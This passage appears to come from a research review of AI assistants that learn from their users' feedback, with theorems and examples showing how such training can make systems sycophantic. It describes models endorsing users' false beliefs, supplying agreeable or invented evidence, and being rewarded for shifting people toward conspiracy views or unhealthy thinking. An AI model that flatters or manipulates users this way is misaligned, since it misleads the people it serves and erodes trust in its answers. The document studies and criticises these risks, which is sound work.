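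In the reasoning experiments, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the first faulty step in a solution to a math problem. Human annotators had already marked the errors, so these users, unlike the person with the cold, could not be mistaken about where the error was. With these correct complaints, training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

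### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward model altogether. After a user replies with a message o, the method looks back at each word of the answer the user was replying to and computes

log( π(word | x, o, earlier words) / π(word | x, earlier words) )

The method scores each word in a response by how much more or less likely it becomes once the model has seen the user's reply, and training shifts the word's probability in that direction. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions about users and models, the method maximizes the hidden reward of whoever is in the conversation. No outside standard applies unless the reply fails to shift the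 model's probabilities.

The same formula is used in two settings. For general improvement, the model was trained on 14,000 logged conversations between users and OpenAI's models. For personalization, simulated users talked to the model as it learned, so each user reply was a reaction to the model's latest version. The reward is refreshed as the model changes only in the second setting.

OpenClaw-RL, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for personal agents, updates the agent's weights after every 16 samples while the user keeps using it. A judge model reads each action together with the user's next message and scores the action +1, 0 or −1 several times. The majority vote is the reward. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a hint that guides training word by word.

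The experiments used three simulated users with fixed preferences: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. On average, a model shared by all three took 10.3 sessions to meet their preferences, while separate models took 15. The teacher wanted friendly comments on homework, which the researchers identified by warm phrases such as "well done!" This criterion can reward praise whether or not the homework deserves it.

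All these systems need something to interpret the user's words, and it matters whether training can change that interpreter. For example, in *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrains a small model each night on one user's reactions but uses a separate, frozen model to interpret them.

### Notes that the user corrects

Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), from Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), updates a written memory instead of the model's weights. Before acting on a request such as "bring me my favorite drink", the agent searches its notes about that user. If it finds nothing relevant, it first asks the user and stores the answer. If the user objects to what the agent did ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), a language model decides whether the remark contains a lasting preference. If it does, the agent merges it with a similar existing note or adds a new one.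 The agent ignores remarks such as "thank you".

The user gives the verdict in words, and a model decides whether to keep it. Liang and colleagues tested this in household and shopping tasks with simulated users, whose preferences they switched halfway through. After the switch, in household tasks where the agent had to rely on memory, PAHF succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. An agent that could ask questions beforehand but could not learn from corrections succeeded only 35.7% of the time, because its old notes gave it no apparent reason to ask.

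Corrections clearly help when tastes change for outside reasons, and the theory behind PAHF considers no other kind of change. It counts a mistake whenever the agent's action differs from the best action under the user's current preferences. If those preferences switch at most K times in T tasks, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to at most

K + γ × T × m^(−k)

where γ is the share of ambiguous tasks and the agent may ask k questions about each, every one of which narrows the possibilities by a factor of m. Nothing in the count depends on why the preferences switched. If an agent served Coke so often that the user came to like it, serving Coke would stop being a mistake.

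PAHF gives the agent no incentive to cause such a change, because it does not train the agent to earn approval. It can still contribute to one by accident, because a note stays until the user objects to it, and people may not object to what they have grown used to. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes personalization through memory in general as a continuous loop, in which each interaction updates a model of the user and that model steers the agent's next action.

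### Engagement as success

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. A decision to offer help scores 1 if the user engages with the offer and 0 if the user rejects it. Learning from these scores alone could lead Coco to stop offering help, since the user can't reject an offer it never makes. The same on-device model therefore also looks back for missed chances, such as when the user repeated an operation, got stuck or turned to another AI tool. It then writes corrected versions of the poor decisions, and Coco updates its prompt or a small set of added weights to match them.

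Ten people used Coco for a week on their own work. Shao and colleagues scored it each day by

2 × (thumbs-up) / (2 × (thumbs-up) + rejected offers + requests made while Coco was silent)

The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This is the only result among these systems that comes from real people reacting to an assistant as it adapted to them. Coco may have learned when its users wanted help. The users may also have become more willing to accept offers, or stopped asking for help themselves, and either change would raise the score. All ten users had the adapting version, so the study cannot separate these effects.

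At least one participant began using quiz questions after Coco suggested them while she was studying, and over the following days Coco became better at timing the suggestion. This influence looks good, but the score would have risen the same way if she had taken up a bad habit. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns of behavior, and they call for measuring learning and lasting benefit as well as acceptance. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of such assistants, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also argue that the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether an assistant is worth having.

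Coco's training also does less than its formal objective describes. That objective sums present and future feedback, so in principle an offer could earn credit for making the user more receptive next week. But the actual procedure labels each decision by what followed it and does not pass credit back from later weeks. It also trains only the component that decides when to help, while a separate agent writes the help. The training could therefore influence the user's opinions only through the timing of help, which is a weak way to change them.

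### Reactions from simulated students

Persona Learning from Feedback (PLF; Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a few reusable styles of helping instead of a reward for each person. For single questions, the styles are warm or impersonal, and concise or thorough. For tutoring, they are direct instruction and interactive guidance. Each style has its own small set of weights added to a shared model.

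In the tutoring experiments, a language model plays a student with a hidden preference for one manner of tutoring, and the student's reply to each tutor message serves as the feedback. For single questions, a critic model explains how the answer should change. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the feedback and produces the word probabilities that the added weights are trained to match. A gate skips answers that the feedback procedure accepts, so training doesn't alter what already works.

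After training, the added weights stay fixed, and a small classifier chooses a manner of answering based on the request or the dialogue so far. A judge model preferred PLF's answers to those of a model given the persona only in its prompt 61.7% of the time. When simulated students changed their preference mid-lesson, the classifier could change the tutor's manner starting with the next message. A real user's complaints can therefore switch the tutor from explaining to asking questions, but they cannot change what either manner was trained to do.

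### Which designs form a closed loop

The table describes each design as it would run with real users, although most of the experiments used GPT-4o or other simulated users instead. "Influenced" refers to the system that learns from the judgment.

| Design | Who supplies the verdict | Already influenced by the system? | Kind of signal | Once or refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI, User-Guided Rewrites | Logged users, subject to a reward model's veto | No, they had used ChatGPT | Reaction | Once |
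| RLHI, User-Based Rewards | A reward model shown a summary of the user | No, the user had used ChatGPT | Inference | Summary made once for training |
| Learning from follow-ups, logged chats | Logged users | No, they had used OpenAI's models | Reaction | Once |
| Learning from follow-ups, live | The current user | Yes | Reaction | Refreshed |
| PLF | A critic model or simulated student | No deployed user is involved | Inference or simulated reaction | Before deployment only |
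| T-POP | The current user | Yes, after the first choice | Rating | Refreshed, then frozen |
| ID-TAP | The current user | Yes, after the first choice | Rating | Refreshed within a session |
| OpenClaw-RL | The current user, as a judge model reads the reply | Yes | Reaction | Refreshed |
| PAHF | The current user, as a model filters the remarks | Yes | Reaction | Refreshed |
| Coco | The current user, plus a model's guess at missed chances | Yes | Reaction and inference | Refreshed |

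RLHI, as tested on logged chats, and PLF only fit people or types of people, which leaves them open to self-agreement but gives them no incentive to influence anyone. The other designs form closed loops, at least until developers freeze them. PAHF's loop runs only through memory, so it can drift even though nothing rewards influence. OpenClaw-RL, T-POP and live learning from follow-ups optimize the system for the reactions of a person it has already affected. They mostly credit each reaction to the answer just before it, which favors quick persuasion over slowly changing someone's tastes.

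A design's place in the table can change even if its learning formula stays the same. RLHI already allows for a persona that the system keeps updating after deployment, which would change the prompt but not the weights. Jin and colleagues want to go further and have a deployed model learn continually from its own users, so that their feedback would shape its later responses. They expect this to bring major gains.

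## Theory of a rater who shares the user's mistake

Self-agreement can make a model endorse a person's mistakes even if its answers never change anyone's mind. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens in an analysis presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They assume that raters' preferences are fixed, and ask when training on a given reward makes a model agree more and what sort of ratings produce such a reward.

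### When training raises agreement

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states a false belief or implies one, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. For a prompt x and an answer y, A(x, y) is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The model's sycophancy is the average of A over these prompts, which is how often it endorses the false belief.

Ideal training, as described earlier, multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results. Theorem 1 gives the exact effect on agreement:

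agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance of two quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together.

The proof uses the weight w = e^(βr) / Z that training gives each answer. These weights average 1, so the agreement rate before training, which is the average of A, equals the average of A times the average of w. The rate after training is the average of A × w. The rate after training minus the rate before is therefore the covariance of A and w.

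So agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, whatever the reason they score well. If antibiotic schedules score well only because they are shorter than explanations of viruses, training on that reward still produces more schedules.

The condition becomes simpler when training pushes only weakly toward reward. For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

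β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

where p is the starting rate of agreement. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. Theorem 2 makes this precise for a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between A and the reward itself is positive on average across the prompts, there is some strength β₀ such that training at any strength up to β₀ raises agreement. This holds because the average covariance is the slope of the agreement rate at β = 0, and a curve that starts out rising must stay above its starting point for at least a short distance. The theorem does not say how large β₀ is.

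### From choices to the reward gap

The gap comes from the choices raters make between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. They summarize these choices in one number:

B = average over mixed pairs of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

Theorem 4 states that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula used to fit the reward model, the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof shows that the two are equal. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats another is the difference between their scores. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model reproduces every choice probability, so its score differences match those log-odds. Averaging the log-odds over all mixed pairs gives B, and averaging the score differences over the same pairs gives the reward gap. Choices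 between two antibiotic schedules help rank the schedules but are not included in B.

B is an average gap, so it can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose that for nine in ten antibiotic schedules, raters choose the schedule over a correction 62% of the time, which puts it half a point ahead. The tenth includes a dangerous dose, so raters choose it less than 1% of the time and it scores five points below the correction. Raters then choose the schedule in 56% of mixed pairs, but the average gap is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5, or −0.05.

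Very weak training on this reward makes the model agree slightly less. Once β passes about 0.04, training makes it agree more, because the ordinary schedules keep gaining probability while the dangerous ones had little to lose. At β = 1, the model's rate of agreement rises from 20% to 27%. Shapira and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which agreeing answers score higher on average but a few corrections score so well that strong training favors correcting. The sign of the gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak.

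Real choices may also fail to fit the formula, which requires leads to add up. If one answer leads a second by a point and the second leads a third by a point, the first must lead the third by two. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers that break this rule, where B is about 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also limit how far the two can drift apart:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

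where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the gap can fall short of B by at most 0.33. A strong lean toward agreement therefore survives an imperfect fit, though a slight one may not.

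### The author-coupling conjecture

If self-agreement contributes much to B, ratings should favor agreement most when the prompt's author gives them. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the prompt's author make models more sycophantic than independent ratings do, but their paper does not test this.

If the conjecture is right, the size of the effect should depend on how common the mistake is. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer with probability a, and everyone else chooses it with probability b. If a share s of the population holds the misconception, independent raters choose the agreeing answer with probability s × a + (1 − s) × b. Authors who put the misconception in their prompts presumably believe it, so they choose that answer with probability a. The difference between authors and independent raters is (1 − s) × (a − b).

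Independent raters are most useful against mistakes that few people share. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the response that agrees with it 73% of the time (a), and people who don't hold it choose that response 47% of the time (b). If one person in ten holds the misconception, independent raters choose agreement about 50% of the time, far less often than the users who made the mistake. If nine in ten hold it, independent raters choose agreement 70% of the time, so using them in place of those users makes almost no difference.

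A reward model fitted to one user's ratings of answers to their own prompts is author-coupled by design, but it may not learn the same thing as a shared model trained on many authors' ratings. Shapira and colleagues point out that B can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same issue, so a shared model can learn a general rule that agreement is good. A per-user model might learn that rule, or only that this user likes answers in favor of antibiotics. If the user keeps asking about antibiotics and never changes their mind, either would lead to much the same answers.

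### A worked example

The effect is easy to calculate if all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a single number:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. If independent raters prefer the agreeing answer half the time and the correcting answer half the time, the reward gap is log(0.5 / 0.5), or 0, so the rate stays at 20% however hard developers train the model.

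Now let the prompts' authors do the rating, and suppose they choose agreement 73% of the time. The gap is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds go from 0.25 to 1.85, and the agreement rate from 20% to 65%. (In this simple case, the correction that Shapira and colleagues derive amounts to taking one point off the reward of every agreeing answer, which would hold the rate at 20%.)

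The result depends heavily on where the model starts. The table uses the same gap of 1 throughout.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The same training that takes a model from 20% to 65% takes one that starts at 2% only to 13%. Shapira and colleagues observe that when a model is confident of an answer whatever the user believes, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and the effect nearly vanishes. The effect should therefore be small for well-known facts, such as what antibiotics do to a cold. It may be larger for obscure facts or a user's own plans, where the starting model may be closer to evenly divided. The last column also shows that confidence gives limited protection against strong training.

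Choosing among drafts can be a stronger push than it looks. Some systems sample N answers and keep the one with the highest reward, and Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for them:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so a tiny gap can have a large effect. In the simple example, the system returns an agreeing answer whenever the drafts include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a model that agrees only 2% of the time, the probability with 64 drafts is 73%. Real rewards vary within each group, which softens the effect, but 64 is the number of drafts that Meta's RLHI ranks when it looks for a preferred answer to train on.

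### What public reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to test sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding that the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

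The answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts by the sign of the gap. A different language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. The gap and the choices were bound to match to some extent, because the same reward model produced both. But the gaps were measured on answers written to instructions, and they still predicted the effect of selection on answers that another model wrote without those instructions. A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning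 also agreed with users more often than the version before that training.

The 30–40% figure is less secure than the sign test. Answers written to support someone may sound warmer or more assertive than answers written to correct them, and the reward models could have been responding to the tone. Some of the prompts also fit the theory poorly. In one, the user asks the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief.

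Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, largely avoided the problem of tone by changing the user's message instead of asking for two kinds of answer. They kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested, some of them newer and stronger than those Shapira and colleagues used, favored the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 31% for the model that led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Two models with eight billion parameters each had rates of 24% and 58%, so developers' training choices seem to matter a good deal.

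Both experiments show that rewards learned in the usual ways often favor a user's mistake. Neither varied who supplied the ratings, so they don't show whether using the user's own ratings would make this worse.

### Users who want correction

The theory allows the gap to be negative. Some people want an assistant to challenge them, and a reward fitted to such a person should reduce agreement. If they choose the correction 73% of the time, the gap is about −1, and the training in the worked example lowers the agreement rate from 20% to 3%. Evenly divided outside raters would have left it at 20%, so this user is better off with a personal reward.

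Some users do want to be corrected. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched six months of posts and comments on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to flattery and agreement. By their keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. One user had set the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors. Others valued its affirmation, especially in times of distress. People who post about flattery are not typical users, so the 8% does not show how many users want correction.

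In a choice experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, and the rest picked one that stayed neutral or challenged them. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

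Other results suggest that few people reward an assistant for correcting them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of an assistant, to either discuss policy or get feedback on emails. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They had not asked for that version, though, and people who seek out criticism might well have rated it higher. Those people may be hard to identify in advance. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, and none of the personal traits measured significantly changed the effect.

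Even people who want to be corrected may still reject a correction, because they pick the answer they think is accurate. As long as the person with the cold believes in the antibiotics, they will pick the schedule and see the correction as the assistant's mistake. They will choose the correction only if it persuades them immediately, or if they trust the assistant's judgment over their own. Whether they do probably depends on the subject. A programmer can run the corrected code and see that it works, while someone with a cold who takes the antibiotics will usually get better anyway. The same user could therefore have a negative gap for code and a positive one for medicine.

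The theorems concern only false beliefs, but a per-user reward model might learn that a user who likes being challenged likes disagreement in general. Training on that model could make the assistant dispute the user's correct beliefs too.

Users who want correction do not necessarily balance out those who want agreement. Suppose half of all users want agreement and have a gap of 1, while the other half want correction and have a gap of −1. A shared reward has a gap of 0 and leaves agreement at 20%. With β at 2, personal rewards raise agreement to 65% for users who want it and lower it to 3% for the rest, for an average of 34%. The average rises because agreement starts low and has little room to fall. If it had started at 80%, the average would have fallen to 66%, but agreement with users who want it would still have risen to 97%.

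## Theory of a rater whom the system can change

Shapira and colleagues hold raters' preferences fixed, so in their theory the model can pick up a user's mistakes but cannot change the user. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The objective is to maximize the total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

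Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) lets the scoring change too. It has five parts:

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of possible world states, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states θ, such as beliefs and moods. T gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. R_θ is the score the person would give a step while in cognitive state θ.

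Each version of a person can have a view about what happens while another version is in charge. For example, someone can object now to being manipulated later, even if they know they would enjoy it by then. When no policy is best by every version's standards, the mathematics alone doesn't show what the system should do. Developers have to choose which versions' scores count, and their choice determines whether the system gains by changing the person.

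### Scoring each step by the current person

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob. At every step, a system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Bob in his natural state and Bob as a conspiracy theorist score these actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
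|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The real-time objective scores each step by the standards Bob has at that step:

total = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + … over H steps

Natural Bob scores the first act of influence at −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each later act at +100. Over H steps, influencing him at every step therefore yields a total reward of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while leaving him alone yields 10 × H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system does better to leave him alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and for three or more steps the best policy is to influence him at every step.

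Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, predictable effects and a permanent change. If the person's average score per step can be higher after the change than any policy could make it without the change, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change, because the recurring gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss from making it.

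The real-time objective is based on the assumption that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. One could argue that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores too, and the model has no rule for which of them should stop first.

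That assumption can produce odd results even when the two versions agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person prefers by five points that the system do nothing, both before and after influence, but scores everything 20 points higher after it. The real-time objective favors influencing them at every step but the last, because influence raises the scores they give.

A per-user reward model would pick up such generosity from thumbs-ups but not from choices between two answers, where the extra 20 points cancel out. With pairwise ratings, a system therefore has less to gain from putting the user in a good mood, though it could still gain from making the user want things that are easier to supply.

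### Keeping the standards the person started with

An alternative is to score every step by the person's initial standards, R_θ0. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him conspiracy content lowers the score by 100 each time, so the system doesn't show it. Changing his views brings no reward, because the standards he would hold afterward aren't used for scoring.

A bad starting state causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward, the best policy under that reward keeps him one. If he drifted back to his natural state, the system would convert him again over his objections at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

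Their therapy example comes closest to a per-user reward model. Developers fit a reward model to the current preferences of a user named Charlie, then train a chatbot in simulated conversations to maximize its long-term score under that model. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help, because Charlie may still hold those views due to the chatbot's influence and will express them again.

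Lock-in goes further than self-agreement, because the system can also gain by keeping the user from giving a mistake up.

Scoring by a person's initial standards doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, wants above all to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him one. He then dislikes the life and would score every further step at −10, but the frozen reward still uses his original standards.

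### How far ahead the training looks

With a horizon of one step, a system optimizing the real-time objective does not influence natural Bob, because doing so reduces reward by 100 and there is no later step to make up the loss. Shorter horizons also rule out influence that takes many steps. These are two reasons to consider training systems to be short-sighted.

Clickbait is the counterexample, because a misleading headline gets a click at once but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also build a case in which only medium horizons are dangerous. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. It is the better policy only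 for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who shortened the horizon from 30 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence.

A system may also look further ahead than its training procedure suggests. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but ranked the candidates by how long the user would probably keep watching in that session, which also depends on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. By the same reasoning, repeated retraining makes an assistant look further ahead if it learns from whether the user comes back next week, but not if it learns only from the rating of each reply.

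### Eight objectives and no clean winner

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose standards should count.

| Objective | Whose standards score the system | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing the person to raise later scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay even within one step |
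| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot aim at anything better than that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with any change to their natural course forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
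| Privileged reward | One version that developers choose | Somebody has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows some influence. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule permits no influence on Bob, which seems right.

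It also permits nothing for Diana, which is less clearly right. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores nudges at +100, even for times when she is tired. These scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, and one that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want different answers in the two cases, for reasons the mathematics doesn't include.

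So a change in a user's standards does not by itself show harm. Kanwal and Tran (2026) start their response from this point in *Constructive Alignment*, noting that schools deliberately shape children's values and that public health campaigns try to change people's taste for smoking. In their view, developers should govern how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy fixed ones, and should ask whether the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Those are sensible questions to ask about Diana, but the question about endorsement brings back Bob's problem, since Bob the conspiracy theorist may well endorse what happened to him.

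### How agreeable answers move belief

Carroll and colleagues simply stipulate that Bob changes. Two papers from 2026 explain how an agreeable assistant could shift someone's beliefs, even if that person isn't gullible.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as biased sampling of evidence. A user holds beliefs p(h) over several hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them, h*, choosing each with the probability they give it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world, and over many replies the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic one draws evidence d from p(d | h*), which is what the world would produce if the user were right. The user takes it for an ordinary sample and updates by Bayes' rule:

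new belief in h = p(d | h) × p(h) / [sum over all hypotheses of p(d | h) × p(h)]

The average new belief in h is this value times the chance of receiving d, summed over every possible d. The chance of receiving d is the sum over h* of p(d | h*) × p(h*), which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. The average new belief in h is therefore p(h), the same as before.

Suppose the person with the cold thinks it 60% likely that antibiotics work. Reports would be favorable 60% of the time if the antibiotics worked and 40% of the time if they didn't. The sycophantic chatbot supplies a favorable report with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A favorable report raises the person's belief to 69% and an unfavorable one lowers it to 50%, so the average belief stays at 60%. With an unbiased source, the average would fall to 58%, because the antibiotics don't work and only 40% of reports would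 be favorable.

The average stays stable while individual users move toward certainty. Each reply is sampled as though the user's own beliefs determined the facts. Over a long conversation, about 60 in 100 such users therefore become nearly certain that antibiotics work and the other 40 nearly certain that they don't, regardless of whether antibiotics actually work.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence, then saw more examples from a chatbot over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2".

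| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confidence results fit the theory well. The evidence on discovery is weaker, because the difference in how often participants found the rule when examples fitted their guess and when examples contradicted it could be chance. Participants who used the unmodified chatbot did clearly worse than those who saw random examples. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, so praise and biased evidence may have separate effects. The puzzle is abstract and carries no stakes,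 and participants had only three rounds, far fewer than a user has with a personal assistant.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the chatbot a more active role. The user starts undecided. In each round, the user states an opinion drawn from their current beliefs, and the bot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. With probability π, the bot replies with whatever claim will most strengthen the stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user then updates their beliefs.

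Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it happened half the time, because the user became convinced of whichever opinion they voiced first. A bot that made up claims at random misled fewer users than one that made up agreeable claims, so feedback from the user's own statements causes part of the harm.

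Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A bot restricted to true statements can still choose which ones to mention, and it misled trusting users more often as π rose. Users who knew the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much, were much safer. They still did worse than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, then became safer again as the flattery became obvious. The truthful bot misled these wary users more than a bot that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than invention. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a critical strength of sycophantic feedback above which a person's opinion can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

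Some evidence comes from real conversations, though from an extreme group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influence each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. The strongest influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Much of the persistence may therefore come from the chatbot staying consistent with itself within a conversation, which involves no retraining. The study had no experimental control, and its labels record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

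### One turn of the loop

These pieces form a cycle in which an answer shifts the rater's belief, the belief changes a rating, the rating changes the reward, and the new reward changes the next answer. The example of the person with the cold illustrates this cycle.

They begin 60% sure that antibiotics work. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer with that same probability. The reward gap is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, and training at β = 2 raises the model's agreement rate from 20% to 36%. The assistant then agrees and supplies a favorable report, which raises their belief to 69%. Developers refit the reward to the user's new choices and train again from the same starting model, and agreement rises to 56%. After one more favorable report and refit, agreement reaches 74%.

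The cycle can also run the other way. At 36% agreement, the first reply is more likely to be a correction. If the user trusts it as evidence, their belief falls to 50%, the gap disappears, and the next refit puts agreement back at 20%. Refitting amplifies the effect of the early answers on the user, so the starting model matters a lot.

The step from answer to belief has the best support. Batista and Griffiths prove their result for an ideal reasoner, Chandra and colleagues show theirs in simulation, and the number puzzle shows something similar in people.

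None of these papers establishes that a change in a rater's beliefs changes their ratings. The example above assumes that ratings track belief exactly, and Carroll and colleagues set the scores in their examples by hand. Rating may also change the rater's preferences without any influence from the assistant. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. A user who repeatedly chooses between pairs of answers could strengthen a slight preference in the same way.

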